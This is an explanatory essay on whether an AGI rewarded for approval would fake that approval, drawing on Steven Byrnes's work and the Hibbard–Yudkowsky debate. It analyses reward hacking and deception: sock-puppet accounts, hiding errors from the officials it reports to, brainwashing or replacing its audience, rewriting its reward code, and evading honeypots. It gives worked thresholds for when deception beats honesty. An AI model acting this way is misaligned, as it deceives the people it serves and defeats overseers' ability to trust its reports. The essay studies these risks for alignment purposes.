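# Whether an approval-driven AGI would manufacture approval signals for itself

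## What an approval-driven AGI is, and the ways it could fake approval

An approval-driven AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) whose reward depends at least partly on being liked, admired or approved of. The idea is modeled on people, most of whom care what their friends and heroes think. That concern keeps many of them honest and helpful when little else would. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems motives their makers would endorse, have asked whether something similar could work in a machine. The obvious objection is that approval can be faked, and a very capable system would be very good at faking it.

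Suppose that an AGI writes research reports for 20 officials who need to know, for example, whether an old dam will hold or which of several vaccines to buy. The designers cannot check every report themselves, so they reward the AGI according to how highly the officials think of it. They hope that it will earn the officials' good opinion by being right and by saying so when it does not know. But it could also open a few hundred accounts that praise its work, bury a mistake in an appendix, or find some way to make the officials less critical people. Whether it would do any of this depends on how the agent works inside and on what exactly the designers reward.

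### The parts of the agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number from a piece of code called the reward function, and becomes more inclined towards whatever led to higher numbers. The agents that matter here also have a world-model, learned values and a planner. The world-model predicts what is true now and what will happen, including what other people believe. The learned values build up from past rewards and make some prospects seem good to the agent and others bad. The planner compares possible courses of action, using the world-model to predict what each would lead to and the learned values to evaluate how good that would be.

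Suppose an AGI discovers an error in last month's report on the dam. Its world-model predicts that a correction will annoy three readers and impress two, and that silence will probably go unnoticed. Its planner compares these outcomes using the AGI's learned values and selects an option. The reward function produces a number only after that choice, and the number slightly adjusts the values for next time.

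So the reward function affects the agent's plans only by shaping its desires, and what the agent comes to want can differ from what the designers reward. In the first months of the job, wanting to be right, to seem right to the readers or to make the number go up may all lead to the same behaviour, so the training history fits any of these desires. The behaviour will differ once the agent sees a way to get one of these things without the others. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, gives an example in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025). Someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to develop a desire to be noticed following the rules, along with a deceptive streak, and to take no pride in the rules themselves.

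In all these cases, the agent tries to obtain approval. Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent need not do so. It picks each action according to how much its overseer would approve of it.

### Byrnes's Approval Reward

Byrnes thinks humans escape the robot's fate at least partly because of an unusual component of their reward function. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) describes how such a component might work in the brain. It divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, learns everything it knows within a lifetime. The other, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely specified by the genes and contains the innate drives. These drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good, act as a reward function.

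A drive about other people's opinions is hard to fit into this picture, because a person's knowledge that a colleague admires them is an unlabelled pattern of activity in the cortex, and the genes cannot specify in advance which pattern it will be. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this in several steps. Crude innate detectors respond to faces, gaits and voices, and switch on a flag that means "another person". A learning circuit picks up which thoughts tend to occur with the flag, so that later the mere thought of a person can switch it on when nobody else is there. While the flag is on, the brain stops attending to its own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. If the cortex is modelling a feeling at that moment, the hypothalamus and brainstem treat it as the other person's, and issue positive reward if a friend seems to feel good and negative reward if a friend seems to feel bad.

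This circuit would make people want their friends to be happy, a drive that Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. It would also do something less expected. The circuit fires hardest at moments such as eye contact, when the friend is very often thinking about the person whose circuit is firing. The person therefore comes to want friends to feel good *while thinking about them*, which is to say, wants to be liked and admired. In 2025 Byrnes named this second drive Approval Reward. (For enemies the signs flip, and the circuit produces schadenfreude and a taste for picking fights. He would leave both out of an AGI.)

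Two details of how people experience approval bear on faking it. According to Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a person wants a friend's approval in proportion to the physiological arousal that thinking about the friend causes, so a hero's approval is worth more than a stranger's. Imagined approval is also rewarding, though less so. Someone saving for a car they won't drive for three months can already enjoy imagining what friends would say about their self-discipline. Byrnes guesses that people get small rewards like this thousands of times a day, and he traces much of human pride to them.

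He gives no formula, but a crude one is useful for the 20 readers. Let *a* stand for how good a reader feels when thinking about the AGI, from −1 to 1, and let *w* stand for how much that reader matters to it. Then the reward is

R = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₀a₂₀.

If every *w* is 1, and 12 readers think fairly well of the AGI (0.5 each) while 8 are mildly unimpressed (−0.25 each), the reward is 6 − 2 = 4. The designers intend the AGI to raise its reward by writing better reports, which might bring the 8 unimpressed readers up to 0.5 as well and the reward to 10.

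All of this is a hypothesis about the brain. In 2024 its author called the division of the brain into two systems rock-solid in his mind, but the particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, no one has yet identified the cell groups in the hypothalamus that would implement these instincts. The design question is worth taking seriously even if the neuroscience is wrong, because programmers could write a reward of this kind whether or not evolution produced one.

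Byrnes argues that an AGI built as a reinforcement learner would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers deliberately wrote one into the source code, and he does not expect them to by default. Nobody yet knows how to write one. Almost all reward functions in the research literature are what he calls behaviorist, meaning that they depend on outward behaviour and the state of the world and ignore what the agent is thinking. An AI also does not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other people, so the same drive might affect it differently. His tentative recipe is to find the AGI's own concepts of human emotions inside its world-model and label them, make it pay attention to people, and then let it solve problems for live humans, who can judge it and are pleased when it succeeds. The programmers could choose whose pleasure counts, which in the formula means giving the 20 readers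 a large *w* and everyone else a small one.

Byrnes considers Approval Reward as a way to make a brain-like AGI less ruthless. He imagines that somebody has worked out how the brain produces intelligence and built a machine on the same principles, only to find that it is ruthless and lies whenever lying benefits it. Sympathy Reward alone would not solve the problem, because an AGI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might keep everyone drugged. Approval Reward counteracts these tendencies. In people, it leads to helpfulness, respect for what others want, and pride in following norms when nobody is looking. He thinks that working institutions depend on it, because unless about 99 per cent of judges and police officers cared about the rules for their own sake, no system of checks would keep the rest in line. An AGI with that kind of pride might correct its dam report because it sees itself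 as an honest analyst, and the three readers' annoyance would not affect its decision.

Byrnes is unsure whether an approval-driven AGI would fake approval. In the discussion below his 2025 essay, a reader pointed out that the drive for approval stays honest in humans because they cannot edit their own minds and other people are hard to fool. An AGI might have neither limit. Byrnes replied that he had "strong concerns", overlapping with the reader's, that Approval Reward would not work in AGI, though he had no proof that it must fail. In the 2026 *Notes*, he argues with himself as a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist predicts that a superintelligence that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then rebuild their brains so that they could adore it more than any human brain now can. The optimist answers that people also take pride in how they would look to a cartoon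 character or to Jesus, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes's own view is between the two. He believes that the better kind of motive can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in some set-ups, and he worries that an AGI will find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest.

Byrnes is interested in reinforcement learners because he believes, unlike many researchers, that large language models will not become AGI. These models already behave somewhat as if they had Approval Reward, which he attributes to their training on human writing. He declines to say whether the resemblance would last in more powerful models, because he thinks imitating humans cannot carry an AI far beyond existing human knowledge. A later result in mathematics is evidence against that claim. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported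 that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. If Byrnes is wrong about language models, the worry about faked approval still applies, but to a machine whose liking for approval comes from human text and from whatever else its makers reward.

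### Seven kinds of counterfeit approval

Counterfeit approval here means approval that the agent produces by any means other than doing what informed, independent people would approve of. Alignment researchers have three overlapping terms for the ways a reward can go wrong like this.

*Specification gaming* means satisfying the stated objective without achieving its purpose. For example, if the 20 readers mistake length for thoroughness, the AGI can pad its reports to win their approval. The readers really do approve, and the AGI hasn't broken any rules or tampered with any machinery.

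*Reward tampering* means changing the reward function, its inputs or the people who supply the feedback, so that more reward registers. In a simple case Byrnes describes, a trainer openly presses a reward button in front of a robot. The robot will probably come to want the button pressed, and sooner or later it will try to seize the button. Byrnes's essay *Reward button alignment* describes the hard problem as an AGI powerful enough to seize the button or brainwash the people who guard it.

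*Wireheading* means getting reward by acting on the reward signal, or on the machinery that computes it, instead of on the things it was meant to track. The term alludes to experiments in which animals pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. An agent will wirehead deliberately only if it has learned to want reward itself. Byrnes notes that such an agent will want to rewrite its reward function to return infinity, while taking care to preserve its desire for reward. An agent that has learned to want the good opinion of 20 people has no reason to do this, because rewriting the reward function wouldn't change their opinion.

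The table lists seven ways the AGI with 20 readers could fake approval, how each affects the sum above, and the term that best fits it.

| Counterfeit | What the AGI does | Effect on the sum | Best term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Runs accounts that pose as independent readers and praise its reports | Adds terms with nobody behind them | Specification gaming |
| Flatterers | Courts readers who praise everything and drops the critics | Moves weight to the easily pleased | Specification gaming |
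| Deceived observers | Hides errors, so that readers think the work better than it is | Raises *a* through false beliefs | Specification gaming |
| Altered observers | Changes the readers' minds until they adore it | Raises *a* by changing who the readers are | Reward tampering |
| Newly created admirers | Builds new minds that are sure to admire it | Adds terms with real admiration behind them | Specification gaming |
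| Imagined approval | Dwells on a picture of delighted readers | Puts an imagined *a* in place of a real one | Wireheading |
| Edited reward code | Rewrites the code to return a huge number | Replaces the sum | Wireheading and reward tampering |

Some entries in the last column depend on how the designers define who counts as a reader. Sock puppets, flatterers and new admirers all exploit a loose definition. If the designers left the definition open, the AGI is gaming the specification, but if they fixed a list of 20 names and the AGI breaks into the list, it is tampering with the inputs. The distinction has some practical use because a more careful rule may stop gaming, while only some kind of barrier will stop tampering.

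The incentive to fake approval can be large either way. In the worked example, better reports raised the reward from 4 to 10, which required winning over eight sceptical officials. Ten sock puppets that each register full approval would raise it from 4 to 14 in an afternoon.

The line between deceived and altered observers is blurry, because slanted reports will eventually change what a reader cares about if they continue long enough. A rough test is whether readers would withdraw their approval if they learned everything. Deceived readers would, but altered readers would still praise the AGI even if the designers showed them the full record of what it had done to them, which makes their case more worrying. New admirers raise a similar difficulty. Their admiration is sincere and is counterfeit only because the AGI arranged for it, so it doesn't show whether the reports are any good.

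Imagining approval is the one way of faking it that people use all day, mostly without harm. The person who saves for a car is enjoying imagined approval. But this can go wrong when the imagined audience stops resembling any real one. Another commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay described replacing the person whose approval they pictured with a fictional character of their own choosing. Afterwards they felt proud of selfish acts that had never made them proud before. This is only one anonymous anecdote, but an AGI with better access to its own mind could presumably make the same swap more thoroughly.

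The designers of a reward can guard against several of these counterfeits before the agent runs by choosing what the reward measures. Sock puppets are the simplest example. If the reward rises with outward signs of approval, such as likes and words of praise (a cue-based reward), ten fake accounts add ten terms to the sum. If it rises with the agent's own estimate of what other minds think and feel about it (a belief-based reward), the accounts may add nothing, because the AGI that runs them knows that no other mind is behind them.

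## Check what the reward is computed from: signs of approval or beliefs about minds

The designers of the report-writing AGI have to turn "the officials think highly of it" into code, and the easy way to do that is to count signs of approval. Let *s* be 1 for a message of praise and 0 for any other message. A cue-based reward is then

R = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ,

where *n* is however many messages arrive. Nothing in the formula depends on who sent a message, or on whether anybody did.

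A belief-based reward starts from the agent's world-model. Let *â* be the AGI's estimate of how good a particular mind feels when thinking about it, from −1 to 1, and let *w* be the weight of that mind, as before. The reward is

R = w₁â₁ + w₂â₂ + … + wₘâₘ,

and the sum runs over every mind that the AGI takes to exist and to have a view of it. Praise can still raise this reward, but only by persuading the AGI that somebody approves.

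The pleasure people get from approval seems to depend at least partly on their beliefs about other people's minds. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes someone who hears a confusing remark from an important person and realises an hour later that it was a compliment. The pleasure comes with the realisation, although there has been no new sign of approval. Presumably it would go just as quickly if the person then worked out that the remark was sarcastic.

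### The dispute over smiling faces

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a magazine column by a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was an early proposal for cue-based rewards. Bill Hibbard wanted to give machines an innate love of people instead of fixed laws of robotics, because he could imagine a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in the laws. Engineers would train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire this recognition into more complex machines as their reward. The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and the predictions would count as rewards too.

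Hibbard was writing about happiness, but one of his suggestions amounted to an approval reward. He proposed rewarding a machine when people wanted to be with it, because a machine that wanted to be with people might force its company on them. He also saw that a crude formula could be dangerous. For example, a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected on a mailing list in 2003 that a machine could satisfy such a reward with drugs, or with vast numbers of microscopic mannequins with the right expressions. He argued that the design would appear to work while the machine was too weak to replace people. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that Yudkowsky was describing a stimulus-response loop, whereas an intelligent mind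 would act on a model of what makes people happy in the long run. Hibbard gave the example that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never led him to think of replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording".

This is an early form of the argument for belief-based reward, though Hibbard used it to defend a largely cue-based one. He knows that a tape recorder isn't his wife, and that knowledge spoils the pleasure. A machine rewarded for the sound of a happy voice would get the same reward from the tape as from his wife, even though it knew it was listening to a tape.

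The two men took up the subject again in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter in which he asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that engineers able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that such pictures would certainly not fool it. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, said the chapter contradicted itself because it described a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

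Yudkowsky (2006), in his first reply under the same title, answered that no separate intelligence checks whether an AI's reward makes sense. The AI *is* its code, so nobody hands it the code to review and return if the code does the wrong thing. In his second reply (2006), he distinguished telling two things apart from sorting them the way the designers want. Any program can tell a smiley from a human face, because the two images differ, but the smiley carries no label that settles whether it counts as a "smile".

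*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with a toy training set that has three human smiles as its examples of smiles, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as its examples of non-smiles. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all of these examples, and so does a rule that accepts anything shaped like a smile, including a molecular smiley face. The examples don't favour either rule because none of them is a molecular smiley face. There are also enormously many other possible rules. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures 256 pixels square, and the number of ways to sort them into two groups is 2 raised to that number. The rule the machine learns depends on how it generalises, and a person who finds the right rule obvious is relying on wishes that the machine doesn't share.

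By 2004 Hibbard had revised the design so that recognition was learned instead of hard-wired. One learning process would keep updating a model of people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognised agreed with it. Another would learn how to behave. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the system now had to recognise agreement as well. His new counterexample was a supply of tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", which would give signs of approval with no real people behind them.

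Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about cue-based reward. Hibbard was surely right that a superintelligence would know a mannequin from a person, but that knowledge would be in its world-model, and his 2001 reward was mostly computed from expressions. If anything, a better world-model makes the problem worse, since it helps the machine find the easiest thing to produce that its recogniser accepts. With belief-based reward, what the machine knows about mannequins would change the reward it gets for making them. That would support part of Hibbard's reply, but Yudkowsky's point about sorting would still apply, because somebody would have to get the categories "person" and "approves" right instead of "smile".

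In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a different error: his machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He said this made the smiley-face argument moot. Altering real people is also a problem for belief-based reward, but it is separate from the problem of sock puppets.

### Likes, buttons and behaviorist rewards

Designers still propose rewards built from cues. The reinforcement-learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton have suggested that future agents could learn from measurable signals in the world, such as profit, exam results and likes. A network would select and combine the signals to suit the user's goal, and would adjust the mixture over time based on the user's satisfaction. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes ways an agent could game these rewards. An agent rewarded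 for the reading on a step counter could attach the counter to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for people's happiness signals could force or modify people to give more of them.

The structure is close to Hibbard's from 2004, with an upper layer of human feedback deciding which signals count. Byrnes's objection is close to Yudkowsky's. If the upper layer can set the weights on 100 different signals, but every possible mixture of them rewards something dangerous, then choosing cleverly among the mixtures does not help. The upper layer's own feedback is also a signal that the agent can force, like the others.

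The reward button mentioned in the previous section is the purest cue. *Reward button alignment* explains how designers could make a brain-like AGI want a person to press it. They would let the AGI learn about the world, switch off or weaken its competing drives, and then press the button a few times where the AGI can see it clearly. Byrnes compares the effect to a few doses of an addictive drug. While the AGI is weak, this desire is useful because the AGI will work hard for the next press. He is unsure what the AGI would do with real power, because that depends on how the learned desire extends to new situations. It might force people to press the button all day, drug them until they wanted to, build a robot to press it, or install more buttons.

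An AGI that had learned to want *a person* to press the button would at first get nothing it wanted from having a robot press it. But the reward function responds to the button, so as soon as the AGI tried the robot it would receive full reward, and its desires would shift towards robots. The designers could try to make the cue harder to forge by using secret codes that only the overseers can hand out, but the AGI could still extort the codes. Byrnes rates this idea, an old one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as only marginally better than a button on a wall.

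All these rewards are what Byrnes (2025) calls behaviorist, meaning that they don't depend on what the agent is thinking. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he argues that under such rewards, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose the designers punish the report-writer whenever they find one of its sock puppets. They will miss some, so training will reward "don't run sock puppets" inconsistently and "don't run sock puppets that the designers will find" every time. The agent's desires should therefore drift towards the latter.

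Byrnes thinks that honeypots, which are tempting chances to cheat that designers set up and secretly watch, are worth having as a check but will not change what the agent wants. A prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes still wants to leave. If a riot kills the guards and a bus is waiting outside, he gets on the bus. His failed attempts taught him to recognise a bad opportunity. Byrnes grants that AI assistants could make detection much better, and that today's chatbots, which companies train partly on human ratings, don't behave like this prisoner. He attributes the chatbots' behaviour to the weakness of the reinforcement learning involved, and expects the problem to appear in agents that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning.

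A belief-based reward is non-behaviorist, because it depends partly on what the agent thinks. Its advantage is that it gives the agent nothing for a sock puppet account itself, whether or not anyone discovers it. Under a cue-based reward, an undiscovered sock puppet escapes punishment and earns full reward. To compute a belief-based reward, the designers need to read the relevant beliefs out of the agent while it runs, which requires interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal activity represents. Byrnes believes that the human brain does a rudimentary version of this kind of reading.

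A non-behaviorist reward doesn't necessarily make an AI easier to align. Byrnes thinks curiosity, a standard example in the research literature, makes it harder. He also says his essay's main shortcoming is that it lacks a detailed account of how the argument for scheming fails when the reward is non-behaviorist. So the case for belief-based reward has to rest on how it handles particular ways of faking approval.

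### Opening 1,000 accounts

The reason for expecting it to handle sock puppets well is a fact about evidence. Suppose that the AGI thinks it equally likely that a certain reader, number 14, does or doesn't approve of it. If she approves, she will write to say so nine times out of ten. If she doesn't, she will write something nice out of politeness two times out of ten. When a kind message arrives from her, the probability that she approves rises to

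(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

Now suppose that the AGI wrote the message itself and signed her name. The message was going to appear whether she approved or not, so both 0.9 and 0.2 become 1, and the probability stays at 0.5. In general,

P(approval | praise, I made it) = P(approval),

where both sides take into account everything that the agent knew when it decided to write. For an invented reader the starting probability is about zero, because there is nobody to do the approving, and any amount of praise leaves it there. The equation needs the agent to know what it has done. An agent that could hide its own authorship from itself would escape, but only by tampering with its own beliefs.

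In a simplified version of the earlier example, twelve of the 20 officials approve of the AGI wholeheartedly and count 1 each, and the other eight are undecided and count 0. Every weight is 1. The AGI opens 1,000 accounts and posts praise from each one.

| What happens | Cue-based reward | Belief-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accounts open | 12 | 12 |
| The accounts open and sway nobody | 1,012 | 12 |
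| The show of praise also wins over 3 undecided officials | 1,015 | 15 |
| In addition, the reward machinery registers each account as 1 per cent of an admirer | 1,015 | 25 |

With a cue-based reward, the AGI gains more from the campaign than it could by writing good reports, which can bring in at most 8 more. If the reward is belief-based, the campaign no longer directly increases it. This large improvement is the main argument for a belief-based reward.

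In the third row, the AGI knows that the crowd is fake, but three officials don't, and their approval is real. The AGI can correctly believe that they think better of it, so the discount doesn't apply to their approval and the AGI receives a reward of 3. A belief-based agent therefore wouldn't value sock puppets in themselves, but it could still use them to win approval from real people.

Whether the advertising pays depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose that, if the officials found out, all 20 would turn against the AGI and the reward would fall to −20. If *q* is the chance of exposure, the campaign beats doing nothing when

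15(1 − q) − 20q > 12,

that is, when *q* is below 3/35, or about 9 per cent. A capable agent could often get the risk lower than that. The belief-based reward has taken away the profit from fakes that influence nobody, and has left the AGI with the motive that Byrnes warns about, of not getting caught by those it does influence.

In the last row, the machinery that detects people makes a small mistake and counts each fake account as one hundredth of a real admirer. The 1,000 accounts together add 10, which brings the total to 25, more than the 20 that the AGI would get if every official adored it. The effect of such a mistake depends on both its size and the number of fakes. If the engineers cut it to one ten-thousandth, 1,000 accounts add just 0.1, but 100,000 accounts add 10 again. People find it tiring to keep up a handful of false identities, but software could easily run 100,000.

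Taking an average instead of a sum would reduce the damage but not eliminate it. With no leak, the average approval is 12/20, or 0.6. The 1,000 leaky accounts have a combined weight of 10, so even if they sway no one, they raise the average to 22/30, or 0.73. With enough accounts, the average approaches 1. The AGI would still gain by opening more accounts, though each would raise the average by less than the one before.

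Some of what looks like a leak could be justified uncertainty. A scripted account obviously has no feelings, but if the AGI gave each persona a rich inner simulation, it might reasonably assign a 1 per cent chance that the persona has a mind and admires it. The arithmetic would then be the same as in the last row. In the extreme case, the AGI creates new minds that really do admire it. A belief-based reward would count their admiration in full, because the AGI's belief in it would be true.

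### Where leaks come from

If the reward machinery could look up the belief "no one is behind this account", approval from that account would produce no reward. According to Byrnes, the brain's reward machinery can't do this, because nothing labels that belief for it and it has to start from crude innate detectors.

Such detectors respond to fairly simple patterns, and they produce both false positives and false negatives. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of a circuit that evolved to warn people of venomous spiders, but also responds to centipedes and harmless spiders and misses a venomous spider that looks odd and keeps still. The circuits that respond to faces, gaits and voices have similar limits. For an AGI, Byrnes would use ordinary machine-learning classifiers for human faces and speech. A sock puppet that consists of text might not trigger these classifiers,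 but one with a generated face and a warm voice would have the features they detect, regardless of what the AGI knew about the face's origin.

People regularly feel concern for things that they know, on reflection, don't warrant it. *Social drives 1* calls such cases false positives and mentions concern for the suffering of teddy bears. Byrnes considers Google engineer Blake Lemoine's attempt to help LaMDA, the company's language model, another example. The things that trigger this concern also vary between people and cultures. Some people care about the feelings of flies, for instance. In a footnote to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until some point between about 1300 and 800 BC. This would help explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit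 other idols.

The errors in the other direction can be motivated. Someone who finds a friend's suffering painful may look away, decide that the friend is fine, or come to see the friend as unimportant or as an enemy. Byrnes describes this for sympathy, and the same incentive applies to approval. If reader 14 despises the AGI, with *w* = 1 and *â* = −1, ceasing to regard her as mattering raises the sum by 1. Winning over an undecided official would raise it by the same amount but take more work. Byrnes regards motivated false positives as a smaller and odder effect for sympathy. They could be more of a problem for approval, because it is always pleasant to find that an admirer is real.

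The other source of leaks is the learning that connects detectors to beliefs. Byrnes gives the example of a spider that someone knows is nearby but can't see. Evolution could build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a spider, but there is no sensor for believing that one is under the bed. If the reaction depended on sight alone, a person could stop the fear by closing their eyes. According to Byrnes, the brain avoids this with a learned predictor, which records what the person is thinking whenever the circuit fires at a real spider. Similar thoughts can later set off the reaction with no spider in view. The same mechanism lets the brain treat a thought about an absent friend as a thought about a person.

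The predictor goes by similarity between thoughts, so a thought that resembles a frightening one can trigger fear even when it isn't about any danger. A person may be certain that a spider is sealed inside a glass box and still pull their hand back when it runs towards them, and that reaction may take many calm encounters to fade. An AGI with the same machinery could know that it runs account 613 and still get a small reward from the thought that 613 loves the new report, because that thought closely resembles the thought that an official loves it.

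This makes the two formulas less distinct than they look. In Byrnes's design, the reward machinery has no direct access to the *â* of each mind. It uses a predictor of *â* that learned from cases in which cues were present, so a belief-based reward of this type still depends indirectly on cues. The learning that lets an absent reader's real opinion count may also let a nonexistent reader's opinion count a little. Engineers who could find and label the AGI's concepts directly would depend less on resemblance, but they would then have to decide for themselves what counts as a person, and Yudkowsky's question about sorting would apply to their labels.

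### Whether a smarter agent would close the leaks

Greater intelligence should remove leaks that depend on mistaken beliefs. Byrnes expects a smart AGI to correct false beliefs quickly, so one that mistook its own accounts for people would soon notice. Learning would also help where there is no leak. On his account, a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward, so an AGI that had hoped to enjoy praise from its sock puppets would try it, get no reward and lose interest.

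Neither process removes a gut reaction that lags behind belief. The AGI already has the right belief about account 613, so it has no error to correct. Because the leak gives a little reward each time, the AGI keeps expecting reward from fake praise, and its desire for that praise survives. With no leak, experience would extinguish the desire, so even a 1 per cent leak makes more difference than its size suggests. A more intelligent AGI would also create more accounts and make them more lifelike.

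The designers might try to fix this by controlling when the gut reactions learn, but this leads to what Byrnes calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma. If the reactions keep updating, they follow whatever the detectors label as a person, and new technology will eventually produce things that the detectors label wrongly. Every convincing artificial face would then train the AGI's reward system to treat artificial faces as people. If the reactions stop updating, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old associations no longer mean what they did. An AGI whose reactions froze before it encountered another AI might count all AIs as people, or none. Byrnes finds both options unattractive but leans towards continued updating, largely because humans already live that way.

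Whether a smarter agent exploits a leak that stays open depends on what it has come to want. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they understand that it would feel good. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so that their future rewards will agree with their present values. Similarly, an AGI that cared about the opinion of its 20 officials could see a leak as something that might make it care less about them, and report it to the designers. But if it had already run a few hundred sock puppets, perhaps only to sway the undecided officials, it would have been collecting small rewards from the puppets all along. Those rewards might have left it unwilling to report the leak by the time it understood the leak well enough to do so.

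## Check whether the agent can shape a real audience

In the sock-puppet example, a fake crowd won over three undecided officials, and the belief-based reward counted their approval in full. Better detectors would not have changed that, because a person's approval is still real when the AGI causes it.

Reader 14 again has an even chance of approving of the AGI. Suppose that instead of forging a message from her, the AGI sends her a slanted report that would win over 80% of readers who don't yet approve. The probability that she approves rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. That figure is correct, and a more intelligent AGI would arrive at it too.

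An agent that works for a high rating from a person might manipulate or deceive that person to get it. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, calls this the hard problem of wireheading, a term from the alignment researcher Abram Demski. In the easy problem, the agent edits the formula that scores outcomes.

The hard problem arises when an agent wants certain people to end up thinking well of it. This desire is consequentialist, meaning it is about how the future turns out, so it gives the agent a reason to steer the world towards that outcome. In a footnote to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes accepts that human Approval Reward produces such desires as well as pride. His example is wanting to meet and impress a real person some day.

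### Deceived observers

Suppose that an honest report on the dam earns the AGI 10 units of approval, added up over all the months in which the officials remember it. A report that hides an awkward measurement earns 30 if nobody notices and costs 100 if somebody does. Let *p* be the AGI's estimate of the chance of exposure. Deception beats honesty when

30(1 − p) − 100p = 30 − 130p > 10,

that is, when *p* is below 2/13, or about 15 per cent.

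A reader who commented on *6 reasons* thought that, among people, this kind of calculation usually favours honesty. The reader wrote that fake billionaires exist, but others usually find them out, and the disapproval that follows makes the fraud not worth the risk. The evidence is hard to judge because the only fake billionaires anyone can name are the ones who got caught. Even if most frauds do fail, the AGI can choose the ones least likely to be exposed. If it had thought of 100 ways to make its reports look better than they are, with chances of exposure spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, they would fail half the time on average. But the AGI would use only the 15 or so below the threshold, and those would fail about 8 per cent of the time.

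The same reader worried that an AGI might fool people in cleverer ways than a human fraud could. Greater ability doesn't lower *p* everywhere. If the dam bursts, everyone will learn that the report calling it safe was wrong, however well the AGI wrote it. But a capable AGI would lie about things that no event will test. For example, if it ranks two vaccines and the officials buy only the first, nobody will find out how the second would have done.

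When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, an image of getting caught and feeling ashamed pops into his head. The pessimist in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that this happens only because getting caught is at least faintly plausible. A superintelligence could find plans for which getting caught is inconceivable. On this view, Approval Reward can produce cooperation among people of similar power, who can catch and shame one another, but it can't restrain an agent that nobody can catch. The optimist answers that pride in one's honesty doesn't depend on the risk of exposure. That may be true, but an AGI that wants only the officials' good opinion doesn't take pride in being honest.

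The designers could try to make exposure more expensive. If it costs *C* instead of 100, deception pays when

p < 20 ÷ (30 + C).

A penalty of 1,000 lowers the threshold to about 2 per cent, and one of 10,000 lowers it to 0.2 per cent, so the penalty has to grow about as fast as the AGI's skill at hiding things. A belief-based reward can't supply penalties of that size. Twenty officials who loathe the AGI produce a reward of −20 a month, so even the original penalty of 100 amounts to five months of unanimous loathing. The designers could add a separate penalty, but it would apply only if the AGI were caught.

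Someone commenting on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* suggested that the human drive may be a stand-in for long-term cooperation, since people turn hostile when they discover they have been tricked. The commenter also mentions governments that deceive their citizens on a large scale. Those citizens might turn hostile too if they learned the truth, but the government controls much of what they learn. The report-writing AGI has a similar advantage, because the officials would normally learn about a problem with the dam from the AGI's reports.

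Training may push the AGI towards deception even before it is good at deceiving people. The designers can choose whose approval it wants, say that of an official called Hugh, but *Notes* warns that they have much less control over how it gets that approval. Whenever Hugh approves, he will express approval, even if the work wasn't honest. Byrnes worries, for a similar reason, that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. To predict Hugh's next reaction, the AGI has to model how it seems to him, and it can often do that without modelling whether its report is true.

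### Selected observers

An agent can also improve its audience's opinion without giving anyone false beliefs, by changing who is in the audience. In the first example, 12 officials at 0.5 each and 8 at −0.25 gave a reward of 4, and better reports could raise it to 10. Even if the reports don't improve, getting the eight critics moved to other jobs raises the reward to 6, and replacing them with eight enthusiasts at 1 each raises it to 14.

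Powerful people do something like this all the time. Byrnes offers two explanations for why flunkies surround them. One is that the powerful can choose their company, and flunkies are pleasant company. The other is that subordinates have the same drive for approval and especially want it from important people, so even someone who started out frank can become a flunky. Byrnes thinks of himself as frank and independent-minded, but the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt an unusually strong pull to please and impress them at once.

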